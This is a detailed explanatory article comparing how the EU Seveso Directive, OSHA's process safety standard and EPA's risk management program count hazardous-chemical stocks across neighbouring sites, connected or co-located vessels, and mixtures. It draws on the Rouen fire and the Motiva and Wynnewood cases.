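The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1994)4* (1994) proposed two rules on neighboring companies for Seveso II. If an establishment had several operators because of mixed ownership or control, they would be collectively responsible for complying with the directive and producing the safety report. National authorities would also add up the stocks of neighboring establishments, and if a group's total reached an upper-tier quantity, every establishment in it would need a safety report. Neither rule is in the current directive.

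The second proposal would have helped with two companies that hold 15 tonnes of chlorine each, because their total of 30 tonnes is above today's upper-tier quantity of 25 tonnes. It would not have helped with the companies that hold 8 tonnes each, because their total is only 16 tonnes and the draft directive applied only to establishments that had reached the lower tier by themselves.

### Domino effects

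Under Article 9 of the current directive, neighboring operators share information, but each still counts only its own stock. The national authority must identify establishments whose location, closeness to each other and stocks could make a major accident more likely or more serious, which is known as a domino effect. Their operators must then exchange the information each needs to account for the overall hazard in its prevention policy, emergency plans and, at the upper tier, safety report. They must also cooperate in informing the public and neighboring sites that are outside the directive.

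These duties apply only between sites that are already in the lower or upper tier. The table applies this rule to two neighboring sites, A and B, that hold only chlorine.

| Chlorine held by A and B | If one operator held both stocks | With two operators |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 tonnes | Lower tier | Neither has Seveso duties |
| 15 and 15 tonnes | Upper tier | Both are in the lower tier, and they exchange information if the authority identifies a domino risk |
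| 30 and 8 tonnes | Upper tier | A is in the upper tier, and B has no Seveso duties |

Article 9 is most useful in the second case, where both operators have prevention policies and can adjust them to each other. Even then, neither has to write the safety report that a single operator would have to write. Article 9 has no effect in the first case. In the third, A's notification to the authority must include any available details of neighboring sites that could cause an accident or make one worse, even if the directive doesn't cover those sites. A therefore has to consider B's chlorine, but B has no matching duty toward A. The Umweltbundesamt likewise concluded that the domino rules cannot make up for splitting a site so that the individual plants fall below the threshold.

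Some countries go further than Article 9 requires. Larsen and colleagues found that safety reports in more than one country examine neighbors that the directive doesn't cover as external sources of risk. Other authorities inspect such neighbors under environmental or workplace law, or require a joint emergency plan for a whole industrial park. A few countries allow joint safety reports, but very few operators have written one. Only two countries had a legal definition of an industrial park, and the inspectors who took part in the work generally thought one was unnecessary.

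### The Rouen fire

In the early hours of September 26, 2019, a fire broke out near Rouen, in northern France, where the land of the chemical manufacturer Lubrizol met that of Normandie Logistique (also called NL Logistique). Lubrizol had an upper-tier establishment, and Normandie Logistique ran warehouses next door. Within two hours the fire had spread over more than three hectares.

ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, describes the warehouse site as four covered buildings, two of which adjoined the chemical plant. The goods inside included packaged products from the plant. French law has three regimes for industrial sites, whether or not the Seveso rules cover them. From lightest to strictest, they are declaration, registration and authorization. The authorities knew the warehouse as a declaration site, but its volume was large enough to require registration.

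The warehouse also had acquired rights. DREAL Normandie (2023), the regional regulator, explains that if a site's regime changes because the government has revised its list of classified activities, these rights let the site keep operating without the permission its new regime would normally require. This may explain why so large a warehouse was still on the lightest regime.

The fire service and the regulator gave figures for the burned stock in a presentation, DREAL Normandie (2020).

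| What burned | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Lubrizol products with a flash point below 60 °C | 13 |
| Lubrizol products with a flash point of 60 to 93 °C | 849 |
| Lubrizol products with a flash point above 93 °C, classed as non-combustible | 4,399 |
| Products at NL Logistique, classed as non-combustible | 4,200 |

The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to ignite. According to the presentation, the products classed as non-combustible behave more like flammable liquids in a fire.

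Lubrizol was already in the upper tier, so adding the two companies' stocks together would not have changed its tier. It would also have added little to the sum for physical hazards. The Seveso categories for flammable liquids generally stop at a flash point of 60 °C, so most of what burned would not have counted as flammable, although some of it may have counted for other hazards.

The boundary between the companies mattered more for the duties that came with the stock. If Lubrizol had run the warehouse as part of its own establishment, its safety report would have had to cover the hazardous substances there. Normandie Logistique did not have to write a safety report, and Article 9 did not require it to exchange information with its neighbor. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale in November 2019, a questioner told the company that it had taken ten days to supply a list of the stored products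 that had burned, and asked whether a stricter regime should have applied to it.

The two neighbors in the Rouen case had a commercial relationship, but the case is not known to involve deliberate avoidance. The warehouse business was authorized in 1953, 29 years before the first Seveso Directive.

France responded by tightening the rules on storage. DREAL Normandie's *Réglementation post-Lubrizol/NL Logistique* describes changes for flammable liquids that also apply to sites under registration or declaration. A neighbor below the Seveso thresholds can therefore face stricter duties for its own stock, even though nobody counts that stock toward the total for the plant next door. In 2023 the regulator's inspectors also looked just outside Seveso sites and found pallets stacked along site boundaries, chemicals stored there with nothing to contain a spill, and a tank of liquefied petroleum gas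 beside a Seveso activity.

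## When does OSHA treat separate vessels as one process?

Suppose a company keeps 8,000 pounds of propane at each end of a large plant. The two stocks would count together under the Seveso Directive, but they may count separately under OSHA's Process Safety Management standard, which would leave each below the 10,000-pound threshold for flammable gases. The standard applies when a single process holds the threshold quantity, so the company first has to work out which vessels belong to the same process.

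OSHA defines a process as any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical, including making, using, storing or handling it or moving it around the site. Vessels count as a single process if they are interconnected, meaning joined by piping or hose. Separate vessels also count as one process if they are placed so that a hazardous chemical "could be involved in a potential release", meaning they are close enough for an accident at one to reach another. OSHA calls these separate vessels co-located.

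### From whole plants to single processes

OSHA's July 1990 proposal did not say how to treat separate vessels. It applied to "processes", in the plural, and set no geographical limit on them. The threshold for flammable liquids and gases was 10,000 pounds "onsite in one location", but OSHA did not explain this phrase or repeat it for the toxic and reactive chemicals on its list. A plant manager could reasonably have concluded that all the ammonia on the site counted toward one total.

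Several of the more than 175 written comments OSHA received asked whether it meant this. In a notice on November 1, 1990, OSHA replied that it "did not intend that facilities aggregate quantities of covered chemicals" (quoted by OSHA in the Federal Register, 2007). It gave the example of a plant that uses small quantities of a chemical in many places. If the chemical's threshold is 1,000 pounds, the plant might hold more than that in total, but OSHA thought it unlikely that all of it would escape at once. OSHA also asked for views on how close two places of use could be before their stocks should count together.

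Shell, BP, Amoco and Union Carbide supported counting by process, which would also leave them with fewer duties than counting by plant. In the preamble to the final rule, OSHA (1992) acknowledged that a few participants wanted all of a plant's stock to count. Most who discussed the question agreed with OSHA that small amounts spread over several processes were less likely to cause a catastrophe than a threshold quantity in a single process.

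This reasoning is sound for limiting the size of the largest release but weaker for limiting how often releases happen. If the threshold is 1,000 pounds, a plant with ten separate 900-pound stocks has ten places where an accident could release almost that much, and the standard applies to none of them. OSHA accepted that result because it was writing a rule to prevent catastrophic releases, and it had set each threshold at the amount it thought could cause one.

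The final rule of February 1992 applied to "a process" in the singular, and OSHA added the sentence about vessels. OSHA took the idea from *Management of Process Hazards*, an American Petroleum Institute document usually called API 750. That document defined a facility as all the buildings and equipment likely to be involved in a catastrophic release, either because they were physically connected or because they were close together. OSHA kept both grounds, but where API 750 applied the release condition to connected and nearby equipment alike, OSHA's sentence places it after the separate vessels. Lawyers have since argued over whether it also applies to the connected ones.

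OSHA did not settle how likely an accident must be to spread between separate vessels for them to count as one process. The definition requires only that a chemical "could" be involved in a release, but the preamble refers to a "reasonable probability" that an event such as an explosion would affect nearby vessels. OSHA left employers to judge whether vessels farther apart would interact in an accident.

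### The Motiva terminal

OSHA kept the phrase about flammable liquids and gases "on site in one location" in the final rule, still without explaining it. Because of that phrase, OSHA lost a case in 2006 before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body that hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations.

OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Motiva Enterprises, LLC* concerns a propane refinery in Delaware City, Delaware, and a loading terminal next to it, across a wire fence. Motiva ran both. Seven tanks on the refinery side could each store up to 100,000 pounds of propane and normally held more than 10,000. A pipe from each tank crossed over the fence to the terminal, where truck drivers attached a hose, typed in the amount they wanted and started a pump. About 39,000 pounds could flow into a truck in half an hour, but the pipes together could not hold 10,000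 pounds at once.

Motiva accepted that the standard applied to its refinery but denied that it applied to the terminal, which a different division ran. OSHA had cited the terminal in 2002 and proposed a penalty of only $2,500, but losing the case would have made the terminal subject to all the standard's duties. An administrative law judge sided with OSHA in 2003. He reasoned that storing the propane, piping it over the fence and loading it into trucks were one continuous activity, and that the definition of a process was more concerned with activity than with location.

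The commission reversed his decision and vacated the citations. It agreed that the tanks held enough propane to meet the threshold. But the process also had to be "on site" and "in one location", and OSHA's only argument on this point was that the tanks and the terminal were interconnected. In the commission's view, that argument left these words with no meaning of their own. The facts both sides had agreed on also did not give the distance from the tanks to the terminal, or show that a release at one could involve the other.

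OSHA therefore lost because of gaps in its case, and the commission did not decide that loading terminals are exempt. It left the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA, to explain what the phrase meant. The provision on listed toxic and reactive chemicals does not contain the phrase, so Motiva could not have relied on the phrase if the pipes had carried one of those chemicals. In an article on Mondaq, Motiva's law firm described the standard's coverage as "unclear and controversial".

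In June 2007, OSHA explained that it interprets "on site in one location" to mean that only chemicals within contiguous areas controlled by one employer or a group of affiliated employers count. "Contiguous" can mean touching or nearby. Within those areas, OSHA applies its usual tests of interconnection and co-location. Suppose a tank inside a company's fence holds 7,000 pounds of propane, and a pipeline leading away from it holds another 5,000 pounds beyond the company's land. Only the 7,000 pounds count, even though the tank and pipeline are connected.

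Motiva's terminal would probably meet this test, because it adjoined the refinery, the same company controlled both, and pipes joined them. OSHA admitted that its reading left much overlap between "one location" and "process", but argued that some redundancy was inevitable. The history supports that argument, because OSHA wrote "one location" in 1990 to signal that a plant need not add up all its stock, and the later sentence about vessels made the same point more precisely. Even so, OSHA ended up close to the position that the commission had rejected, except that it added the property line as a limit.

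### What OSHA has to prove

OSHA also explained in the 2007 notice how its burden of proof differs between interconnected and co-located vessels. Two tanks on the same site might each hold 6,000 pounds of propane. To count them together when no pipe or hose joins them, OSHA has to show that a release from one could contribute to a release from the other. This takes evidence about the distance between the tanks and how propane behaves when it leaks and burns. If a pipe does join them, OSHA only has to prove that the pipe is there. Under the standard, everything in the connected system is then presumed able to take part in a catastrophic release, so the tanks count as 12,000 pounds.

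The presumption makes physical sense because a pipe can carry fire, pressure or more of the chemical from one vessel to another. It also means OSHA does not have to model an accident for every pair of vessels in a refinery. But it will sometimes treat two vessels as one process when no realistic accident would involve both, such as small tanks at opposite ends of a long, narrow pipe. Although pipes joined the tanks to the terminal in Motiva, the commission still looked for evidence that a release could spread. OSHA's 2007 position is that such evidence was never needed.

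One of OSHA's arguments for this position rests on a misquotation. OSHA argued that "the presence of the word 'or'" between interconnected and co-located vessels creates two separate routes to coverage. But the word is "and" in the official text of the standard, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 29 CFR 1910.119*, and in the definition as OSHA first announced it in the 1992 preamble. A few days after publishing the rule, OSHA issued *Corrections to Final Rule on Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992), which fixed misspellings of "than" and "safely" but did not change the "and". The copy of the standard attached to a recent OSHA paperwork filing, which omb.report reproduces, also has "and".

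OSHA quoted the definition correctly near the start of the 2007 notice but later quoted it with "or". The "or" may have come from EPA. EPA's *What is the definition of "process"?* gives a nearly identical definition that uses "or", and in the notice OSHA described the two definitions as identical.

The slip weakens OSHA's argument but probably not its conclusion. The word "and" is most naturally read as adding connected vessels to separate ones placed where a release could spread. An employer might argue that vessels must meet both conditions to form one process, but that reading is hard to sustain because the vessels in the second half of the sentence are "separate" and so cannot be the connected ones. So if two connected tanks hold 4,000 pounds of propane each, and a third, unconnected tank with 3,000 pounds is close enough to burn with them, the process holds 11,000 pounds. OSHA described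 the sentence in much the same way in 1992, when it wrote that the quantities in interconnected and nearby vessels would be aggregated. In *Scalia v. Wynnewood Refining* (2020), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, worked from the text with "and" and agreed with OSHA about the burden of proof.

### Two propane tanks and two ammonia tanks

OSHA explains how it applies these tests in CPL 02-01-065, a directive to its inspectors that took effect on January 26, 2024. It replaced a 1994 directive and reorganized existing policies as questions and answers, according to AIHA's *OSHA Updates Enforcement Document for Process Safety Management Standard* (2024). The directive is guidance and does not have the force of a regulation.

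The directive does not appear to have changed since. OSHA still listed it as current in November 2025, and the newest entries in OSHA's *Directives Search*, which run to May 2026, include nothing further on process safety. OSHA has also published no new letters interpreting the standard's definitions since December 2018. Its 2026 regulatory agenda lists a broader revision of the standard, but only as a long-term action, which the law firm Orr & Reno says means that OSHA expects to take no new step on it within twelve months.

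Two of the directive's examples differ only in the chemical, which is propane in one and ammonia in the other. In each, two pressurized tanks hold 8,000 pounds apiece, and no pipe connects them. Each tank stands inside a dike, a wall or bank that can hold everything the tank would spill, and the two dikes share one wall. The threshold for each chemical is 10,000 pounds.

OSHA treats the propane tanks as one process containing 16,000 pounds. Propane that leaks from a pressurized tank is likely to form a vapor cloud that can catch fire or explode, and the dike does not protect the second tank from this. OSHA sees no reasonable condition in which a release from one ammonia tank would cause a release from the other, so it treats them as separate processes and the standard applies to neither.

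The table adds two cases that follow from the directive's other answers. All four involve two tanks of 8,000 pounds.

| Chemical and layout | Quantity that counts | Does the standard apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Propane, no pipe, shared dike wall | 16,000 lb | Yes |
| Ammonia, no pipe, shared dike wall | 8,000 lb in each process | No |
| Ammonia, joined by a pipe with a closed valve | 16,000 lb | Yes |
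| Propane, no pipe, too far apart for an accident to spread | 8,000 lb in each process | No |

In the ammonia example, OSHA would count the two co-located tanks together only if an accident could make both leak. Ammonia is a gas at ordinary temperatures, so some of a spill would drift out of the dike and could injure workers well away from the tanks. That does not affect the count, because the vapor would not break open the second tank.

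A single outside event could do that, such as a crane falling across the shared wall or an earthquake cracking both tanks. OSHA does not discuss such events in the example and considers only whether a release from one tank could cause a release from the other. The definition's phrase "could be involved in a potential release" is arguably broad enough to include them. But if every earthquake counted, most tanks on a site would be co-located, and OSHA would be back to adding up quantities across whole plants.

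OSHA sets no fixed distance at which tanks count as separate, so employers have to decide case by case, considering the chemical and its threshold, the total stock, the conditions in the process and the layout of the site. The first Seveso Directive instead counted installations together if they were less than about 500 meters apart. A fixed distance is easier to check, but it would treat propane and ammonia alike. OSHA's method follows the hazard more closely, but two employers with the same tanks and spacing could reach different answers, and neither would know for certain who was right until OSHA brought a case.

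### Valves and hoses

Once a pipe joins two vessels, OSHA does not let the employer separate them on paper with a valve. The directive deals with several kinds:

- An isolation valve shuts off the pipe between a tank and the rest of the process.
- An excess-flow valve closes by itself when the flow suddenly rises, as it would if a pipe broke.
- A double block and bleed arrangement has two closed valves with an open vent between them, so that anything leaking past one valve escapes into the air before it reaches the other.

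OSHA considers two tanks connected even if the valve between them is closed, so if each holds 8,000 pounds of propane, the process holds 16,000 pounds. Operating procedures and training don't change this, even if they include an instruction never to open the valve while both tanks are full.

OSHA's stated reason is that fires and explosions happen despite such controls. A valve can leak or jam, and a worker can open the wrong one. The standard also requires employers to have and maintain many of these controls. If a required shutoff valve could exclude a tank from the process, an employer could cite that valve to avoid the standard, and would then have no duty under it to maintain the valve.

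The rule can be harsh on a well-designed plant. A double block and bleed arrangement is a much better barrier than a single valve, but OSHA counts neither when deciding whether vessels form one process. The benefit is that inspectors can apply the rule by following the pipes, without guessing how reliable a valve is or whether it was closed last month.

This rule is in some tension with the ammonia example, since a dike is also designed to limit an accident. But a dike works without anyone having to close it, and OSHA considers it only when deciding whether an accident could spread between tanks that no pipe connects.

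Tanks connected by hose are part of one process, just like tanks connected by fixed pipes, even if the employer connects them only occasionally. If, one afternoon a month, workers run a hose between two tanks that each hold 8,000 pounds, the process holds 16,000 pounds that afternoon, and a single afternoon is enough for the total to count. OSHA says an employer who wants to leave such a tank out must be prepared to demonstrate that the process never holds the threshold quantity. OSHA has to prove its case in a dispute over a citation, but it expects employers to have their evidence ready long before then.

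Taking the pipe away does not always separate the tanks either. They may still be co-located, as the two propane tanks are.

### The boiler at Wynnewood

On September 28, 2012, a steam boiler exploded at an oil refinery in Wynnewood, Oklahoma, and killed two employees. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the refinery was shut down for planned maintenance, known as a turnaround. Too much natural gas had entered the firebox, where the boiler burned its fuel. OSHA cited the owner, Wynnewood Refining, for twelve violations of the standard, eleven of them involving the boiler. A judge upheld all twelve and set the penalties at $58,000, according to OSHRC's own decision on the case.

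Both sides agreed that the boiler contained no highly hazardous chemicals. A pipeline linked it to two units that did: a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and an alkylation unit, which makes ingredients for gasoline. OSHRC upheld the citations, finding that the boiler was interconnected with these units and, alternatively, that it was located where a hazardous chemical could be involved in a release.

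Wynnewood appealed to the Tenth Circuit, which ruled against it by two votes to one in October 2020. The company argued that a vessel without hazardous chemicals could not be part of a process. The majority relied on the sentence defining a process as "any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical", which does not require each vessel in the activity to contain such a chemical. Wynnewood had conceded that the text contained no such requirement and relied mainly on the 1992 preamble. The majority declined to consider the preamble because it found the text clear.

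The company's other argument mattered more for counting quantities. It claimed that even a connected vessel belongs to a process only if it poses a risk of a catastrophic release. Lawyers often assume that a condition at the end of a list applies to everything in it, so that in "cars and vans with diesel engines" the cars have diesel engines too. Wynnewood wanted to read the sentence about vessels this way. The majority replied that the items in the sentence are not parallel. "Separate vessels which are located" is incomplete without the condition that begins "such that", so the condition applies only to separate vessels. OSHA therefore had to prove that the boiler was interconnected, but not that it could cause a release.

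Judge Bacharach dissented and would have vacated the eleven citations about the boiler. He wrote that OSHA and OSHRC had relied on the sentence about vessels, so the majority should not have upheld the citations under the one about activities. In his view, the sentence about vessels covers only those that contain a hazardous chemical. He pointed to the preamble, where OSHA wrote that it had added the sentence to clarify when vessels "containing a highly hazardous chemical" form a single process and their quantities count together. He also cited the hearing testimony of the OSHA official who had decided that the standard applied to the boiler. Asked whether a vessel in that sentence would need to contain a hazardous or flammable chemical, the official said he believed so.

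The judges disagreed partly because OSHA uses one definition to determine both which quantities an employer adds up and which equipment the duties cover once the total reaches the threshold. The boiler added nothing to any total, and the two units were already under the standard because of the flammable chemicals they contained. The dissent is persuasive about why OSHA wrote the sentence, since the passage in the preamble is about adding quantities. But that does not mean equipment without chemicals is always outside the standard. Judge Bacharach himself accepted that the sentence about activities can cover such equipment when it plays a part in the process, and he cited an earlier case, Delek Refining, in which OSHRC had decided this.

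Two connected tanks of propane would count together even under Judge Bacharach's dissent, because both contain a hazardous chemical. He did not decide whether OSHA must also show a risk of release. The majority's ruling is binding in six states, which the law firm Bracewell lists as Oklahoma, Kansas, New Mexico, Colorado, Wyoming and Utah. Elsewhere, OSHA can cite the ruling to support its 2007 notice, but courts are free to disagree.

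The court upheld the citations on interconnection, so it did not consider whether the boiler was also co-located or how probable the spread of an accident has to be. It also did not examine how direct a connection must be, because Wynnewood raised that challenge too late. OSHRC had consulted dictionaries and decided that an "indirect, physical link" through a pipeline was enough. How direct the link must be matters at a refinery, where an inspector who followed the pipes far enough could reach almost any piece of equipment.

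### Connected equipment that cannot cause a release

OSHA's directive contains a limit that the Tenth Circuit did not require. It sets out three steps for finding where a process ends:

1. The employer identifies all the vessels that are interconnected or co-located, ignoring valves and other controls.
2. It checks whether they hold a threshold quantity of a hazardous chemical at any time.
3. If they do, it considers each part of the process that contains no hazardous chemical, and asks whether that part could cause a release or interfere with efforts to limit one.

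Connected equipment downstream of the process falls outside the standard if it can do neither of these things and does not itself hold a threshold quantity. The employer can use its process hazard analysis to check where the boundary lies, and has to check again when it changes the process.

In one of OSHA's examples, a system feeds nitrogen into the space above the liquid in two flammable-liquid tanks to keep an explosive mixture of vapor and air from forming. If the supply failed, the tanks could explode, so OSHA counts the nitrogen system as part of the process. The system would no longer count if the employer's analysis later showed that a failure could no longer cause a release or make one worse, but the employer would have to be able to explain why. OSHA also includes a refinery boiler that burns gas collected from other units, partly because the refinery uses the boiler's steam to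 smother flammable material that builds up inside heaters.

OSHA's policy is therefore narrower than the rule the Tenth Circuit approved. In court, OSHA only had to show that the boiler was connected, but the directive lets an employer exclude connected equipment from the process by showing that it is harmless. OSHA traces this allowance to letters it wrote in 1997 and 2008, and kept it in 2024, more than three years after winning the case. An employer can plan around the allowance with some confidence, since OSHA's inspectors are supposed to follow the directive. It would be a weaker defense in court, because the directive is not a regulation and the majority in Wynnewood found no such exception in the regulation's text.

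The Wynnewood boiler would probably have counted as part of the process anyway. OSHRC found in the alternative that the boiler was located where a hazardous chemical could be involved in a release, and an employer could hardly claim that a boiler in that position was unable to cause a release.

The order of the steps also prevents an operator from using the allowance to get below a threshold. If two connected tanks each hold 8,000 pounds of propane, the second step counts all 16,000 pounds. The third step applies to equipment that contains no hazardous chemical, so it can't remove either tank from the total.

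## How does EPA's way of counting differ from OSHA's?

EPA took its definition of a process almost word for word from OSHA. Both agencies count vessels as one process if they are interconnected or if one accident could involve them all. But one agency can cover a set of tanks that the other does not, because they add up different substances and differ on whether a total equal to the threshold is covered.

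### The stationary source and the process

EPA defines "process" and "stationary source" in 40 CFR 68.3. Under section 68.10, an operator's duties begin when any one process at the source contains more than the threshold quantity of a regulated substance. To check this under section 68.115, the operator adds up the substance in the process, leaving out any exempt amounts, and compares the total with the listed threshold.

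EPA's count cannot extend beyond a single stationary source. A stationary source includes the buildings, equipment and activities that belong to the same industrial group, stand on contiguous properties, are under common control and could have an accidental release. A railroad or pipeline right-of-way does not by itself make two properties contiguous, so a company's plants ten miles apart are not a single source just because its own pipeline connects them.

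Within that boundary, EPA still counts by process. A food company might have four separate refrigeration systems on one site, each with 9,000 pounds of ammonia. Together they hold 36,000 pounds, but no process exceeds the 10,000-pound threshold, so the program does not apply. The Seveso Directive would count all 36,000 pounds together. If several processes exceed their thresholds, the operator files a single risk management plan for all of them.

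OSHA similarly counts only within contiguous areas under one employer or a group of affiliated employers, but unlike EPA's definition, its 2007 explanation doesn't require the operations there to belong to the same industrial group. This could matter where one company runs two kinds of business side by side. If a pipe joined 6,000 pounds of ammonia in one business to 6,000 pounds in the other, OSHA would count 12,000 pounds, but under the wording of EPA's definition, the two businesses could be separate sources with 6,000 pounds each.

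### Exactly 10,000 pounds of ammonia

Both agencies set the threshold for anhydrous ammonia at 10,000 pounds. OSHA's duties begin at the threshold and EPA's begin only above it, so a process with exactly 10,000 pounds falls under OSHA's standard but not EPA's program.

Few operators could measure the ammonia in a large refrigeration system to the nearest pound, so this difference matters mainly to a company that sets its own limit on how much it holds. A limit of 10,000 pounds would keep the company out of EPA's program but not OSHA's standard.

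Once a process exceeds EPA's threshold, OSHA's count also affects how much EPA requires. EPA puts any process that is subject to OSHA's standard in Program 3, its strictest level, unless the process qualifies for the least strict level.

Differences between the EPA and OSHA lists can matter far more than a difference of one pound. The OSHA figures below come from the agency's 2024 directive to inspectors. The Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (2024) reproduces that directive and adopts it for Alaska.

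| Substance | OSHA threshold | EPA threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 lb | 10,000 lb |
| Ammonia in water | 15,000 lb, if above 44 percent | 20,000 lb, if 20 percent or more |
| Phosphine | 100 lb | 5,000 lb |
| Oleum (fuming sulfuric acid) | 1,000 lb | 10,000 lb |
| Methyl bromide | 2,500 lb | none |
| Toluene diisocyanate | none | 10,000 lb |

A food plant that fumigates with 1,000 pounds of phosphine has ten times OSHA's threshold quantity but only a fifth of EPA's. Conversely, a tank with 100,000 pounds of 30 percent ammonia solution contains 30,000 pounds of ammonia, which exceeds EPA's threshold, but the solution is too weak for OSHA's list.

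Operators in EPA's program must submit a plan, and EPA's *Fact Sheet* puts the number of facilities in the program at about 11,500. OSHA does not ask employers to register the processes its standard covers, so it is hard to say how many processes fall under one set of rules and not the other.

### Which substances go into the total

OSHA adds up all the flammable gases in a process and, separately, all the flammable liquids. Each total has a threshold of 10,000 pounds. OSHA counts each toxic or reactive chemical on its list alone, against that chemical's own threshold.

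EPA counts each listed substance separately, including the flammable ones. EPA's *Determining thresholds for different chemicals in interconnected vessels* gives the example of a vessel with 6,000 pounds of butane connected to one with 6,000 pounds of propane. The two vessels are a single process, but neither gas exceeds its 10,000-pound threshold. EPA's program therefore does not apply, although the general duty clause does.

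OSHA would add the two gases, get 12,000 pounds of flammable gas, and apply its standard unless an exemption applied. OSHA's answer makes more sense physically, because both gases burn readily and a fire at the connecting pipe could release both. EPA's result follows from the wording of section 68.10, which refers to a threshold quantity of "a regulated substance", in the singular.

EPA counts the gases differently if the operator mixes them. A mixture of butane and propane is flammable enough that EPA treats its whole weight as the regulated substance, so 12,000 pounds of it exceeds the threshold. The plant still holds the same amount of each gas, and the danger is much the same. An operator with an open valve between the two vessels therefore needs to know whether their contents mix.

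The table applies both agencies' rules to four processes, assuming that no exemption applies.

| Contents of one process | OSHA | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 lb of butane and 6,000 lb of propane, in connected vessels | Covered, with 12,000 lb of flammable gas | Not covered, with 6,000 lb of each |
| 12,000 lb of a butane and propane mixture | Covered | Covered |
| 9,000 lb of propane and 9,000 lb of a flammable liquid that EPA does not list | Not covered, because gases and liquids have separate totals | Not covered |
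| 9,000 lb of ammonia and 4,500 lb of hydrogen chloride | Not covered | Not covered |

The Seveso summation rule is broader than either agency's because it adds the ratios of quantity to threshold for all substances with the same kind of hazard. With the American thresholds, the ammonia and hydrogen chloride in the last row would add up to 9,000/10,000 + 4,500/5,000, or 1.8.

OSHA's adding rule can cover sites very unlike chemical plants. In one of OSHA's examples, a warehouse stores aerosol cans of shaving cream and hair spray, propelled by butane, isobutane and propane. The cans are close enough for fire to spread between them, so OSHA treats them as one process and adds up their propellant. If each can held four ounces of propellant, 40,000 cans would reach the threshold.

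### Mixtures and fuels

For toxic chemicals in a mixture, both agencies generally count only the weight of the chemical itself, whereas the Seveso Directive usually counts the whole mixture. In OSHA's example, 2,000 pounds of a solution that is half chloropicrin, a toxic liquid, counts as 1,000 pounds, which is above the chemical's 500-pound threshold. Both agencies usually ignore a toxic chemical that makes up less than 1 percent of a mixture or gives off very little vapor.

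OSHA counts a flammable mixture at its full weight. In its example, 8,000 pounds of flammable liquid is mixed with 2,000 pounds of a solid that does not burn. If the mixture as a whole is still a flammable liquid, all 10,000 pounds count and the mixture meets the threshold, though the liquid alone would not. EPA also counts the full weight if a listed flammable substance makes up at least 1 percent of the mixture, unless the operator demonstrates that the mixture's flammability rating is below 4, the highest on the National Fire Protection Association's scale.

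The agencies' exemptions for fuel overlap but differ. OSHA exempts hydrocarbon fuel that a workplace burns only for its own use, unless the fuel is part of a process containing another highly hazardous chemical. EPA excludes any flammable substance on its list that a facility uses as a fuel or that a retail facility holds for sale as a fuel. If the butane and propane in EPA's example only heated the plant, neither agency would normally count them.

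OSHA and EPA treat hydrogen fuel for forklift trucks differently. Hydrogen contains no carbon, so OSHA's exemption for hydrocarbon fuels does not cover it, and OSHA applies its standard to a process with 10,000 pounds or more. EPA's fuel exclusion applies to hydrogen because it is on the agency's list of flammable substances.

EPA and OSHA can also differ on whether to count propane that fuels a thermal oxidizer, a device that burns pollutants out of air. In OSHA's example, a vent pipe connects the oxidizer to a process that the standard already covers, so the propane loses its exemption and counts. EPA's exclusion has no condition about connections, so under its wording the same propane would not count.

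### Which nearby vessels form one process

Like OSHA, EPA gives no fixed distance at which separate vessels stop being co-located. The operator must judge whether one accident could involve both. EPA's *Applicability of program levels and prevention program requirements for co-located vessels* gives the example of a tank holding a million pounds of toluene diisocyanate, a toxic liquid, close to equipment containing chlorine. EPA's program covers both substances, but OSHA's list includes only the chlorine. The tank alone would be in Program 2, while the chlorine equipment is in Program 3.

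EPA tells the operator to consider events such as a fire, explosion, collapse or collision. If an event that released one substance could also release the other, or hamper efforts to contain it, the tank and the chlorine equipment are a single process. Both are then in Program 3 and subject to OSHA's standard. The operator does not add the two weights, because the substances are different. Counting the equipment as one process extends the stricter duties to the tank, much as OSHA's standard covered the boiler at Wynnewood.

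EPA's list of events may be broader than OSHA's test. OSHA treats two ammonia tanks with a shared dike wall as separate because a release from one would not cause a release from the other. But EPA's list includes collisions, and a falling crane could break both tanks. Under EPA's wording, an operator might therefore count two 8,000-pound tanks as 16,000 pounds, while OSHA would count them separately. EPA's answer is about different chemicals and does not discuss such a case.

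EPA expects the operator to make this judgment in the process hazard analysis, which employees have a right to see, so there is a record others can check. However, the operator in EPA's example has to write a hazard analysis anyway, because the chlorine is above its threshold.

For two ammonia tanks of 8,000 pounds each, the operator makes the judgment earlier, and it determines whether EPA's program applies at all. If the operator decides that the tanks are separate, neither exceeds the threshold, and the program does not require a hazard analysis. Under Section 68.115, operators must document the vapor pressure or flammability rating they use to exclude a mixture from the count, but the section has no such requirement for decisions about co-location. A written record is therefore least certain in cases like this one, although a careful operator would keep one in case an inspector disagreed.

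### The worst case uses one vessel

EPA adds vessels together to decide whether its program applies, but considers them separately when estimating how far an accident could reach. The worst-case release is the one that would carry a dangerous concentration, blast or heat the farthest, and it normally involves the largest amount in any single vessel or pipe. EPA says an operator need not add the contents of two vessels joined through a closed valve for this purpose. EPA's *Do quantities in co-located vessels have to be aggregated for worst-case release* likewise uses only the largest amount in a single vessel when several co-located vessels form one process.

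If a pipe joins two tanks that each hold 8,000 pounds of ammonia under pressure, the process has 16,000 pounds and exceeds the threshold. The worst-case release is only 8,000 pounds, the contents of one tank. The operator assumes that all of it escapes as gas in ten minutes, unless a barrier such as a dike would slow it down. A single tank holding 16,000 pounds would count the same toward the threshold but have twice the worst-case release.

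| Stock of ammonia | Quantity compared with the threshold | Worst-case release |
|---|---|---|
| One tank of 16,000 lb | 16,000 lb | 16,000 lb |
| Two connected tanks of 8,000 lb | 16,000 lb | 8,000 lb |
| Two tanks of 8,000 lb, no pipe, but close enough to form one process | 16,000 lb | 8,000 lb |

In its worst-case calculation, EPA gives operators credit for precautions that would not keep a process below the threshold. OSHA counts two connected tanks together even if the operator has a written instruction to keep the valve between them shut, but EPA lets the operator reduce the worst-case quantity by setting a written limit on how full a tank may be. The operator also gets credit for a dike that would survive the accident, but not for alarms or automatic shutoff valves, because they need power or a person to work.

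The operator must base the scenario on a smaller vessel instead of the largest one if the smaller vessel is hotter, under higher pressure or nearer the edge of the site, and its contents would reach farther beyond the boundary.

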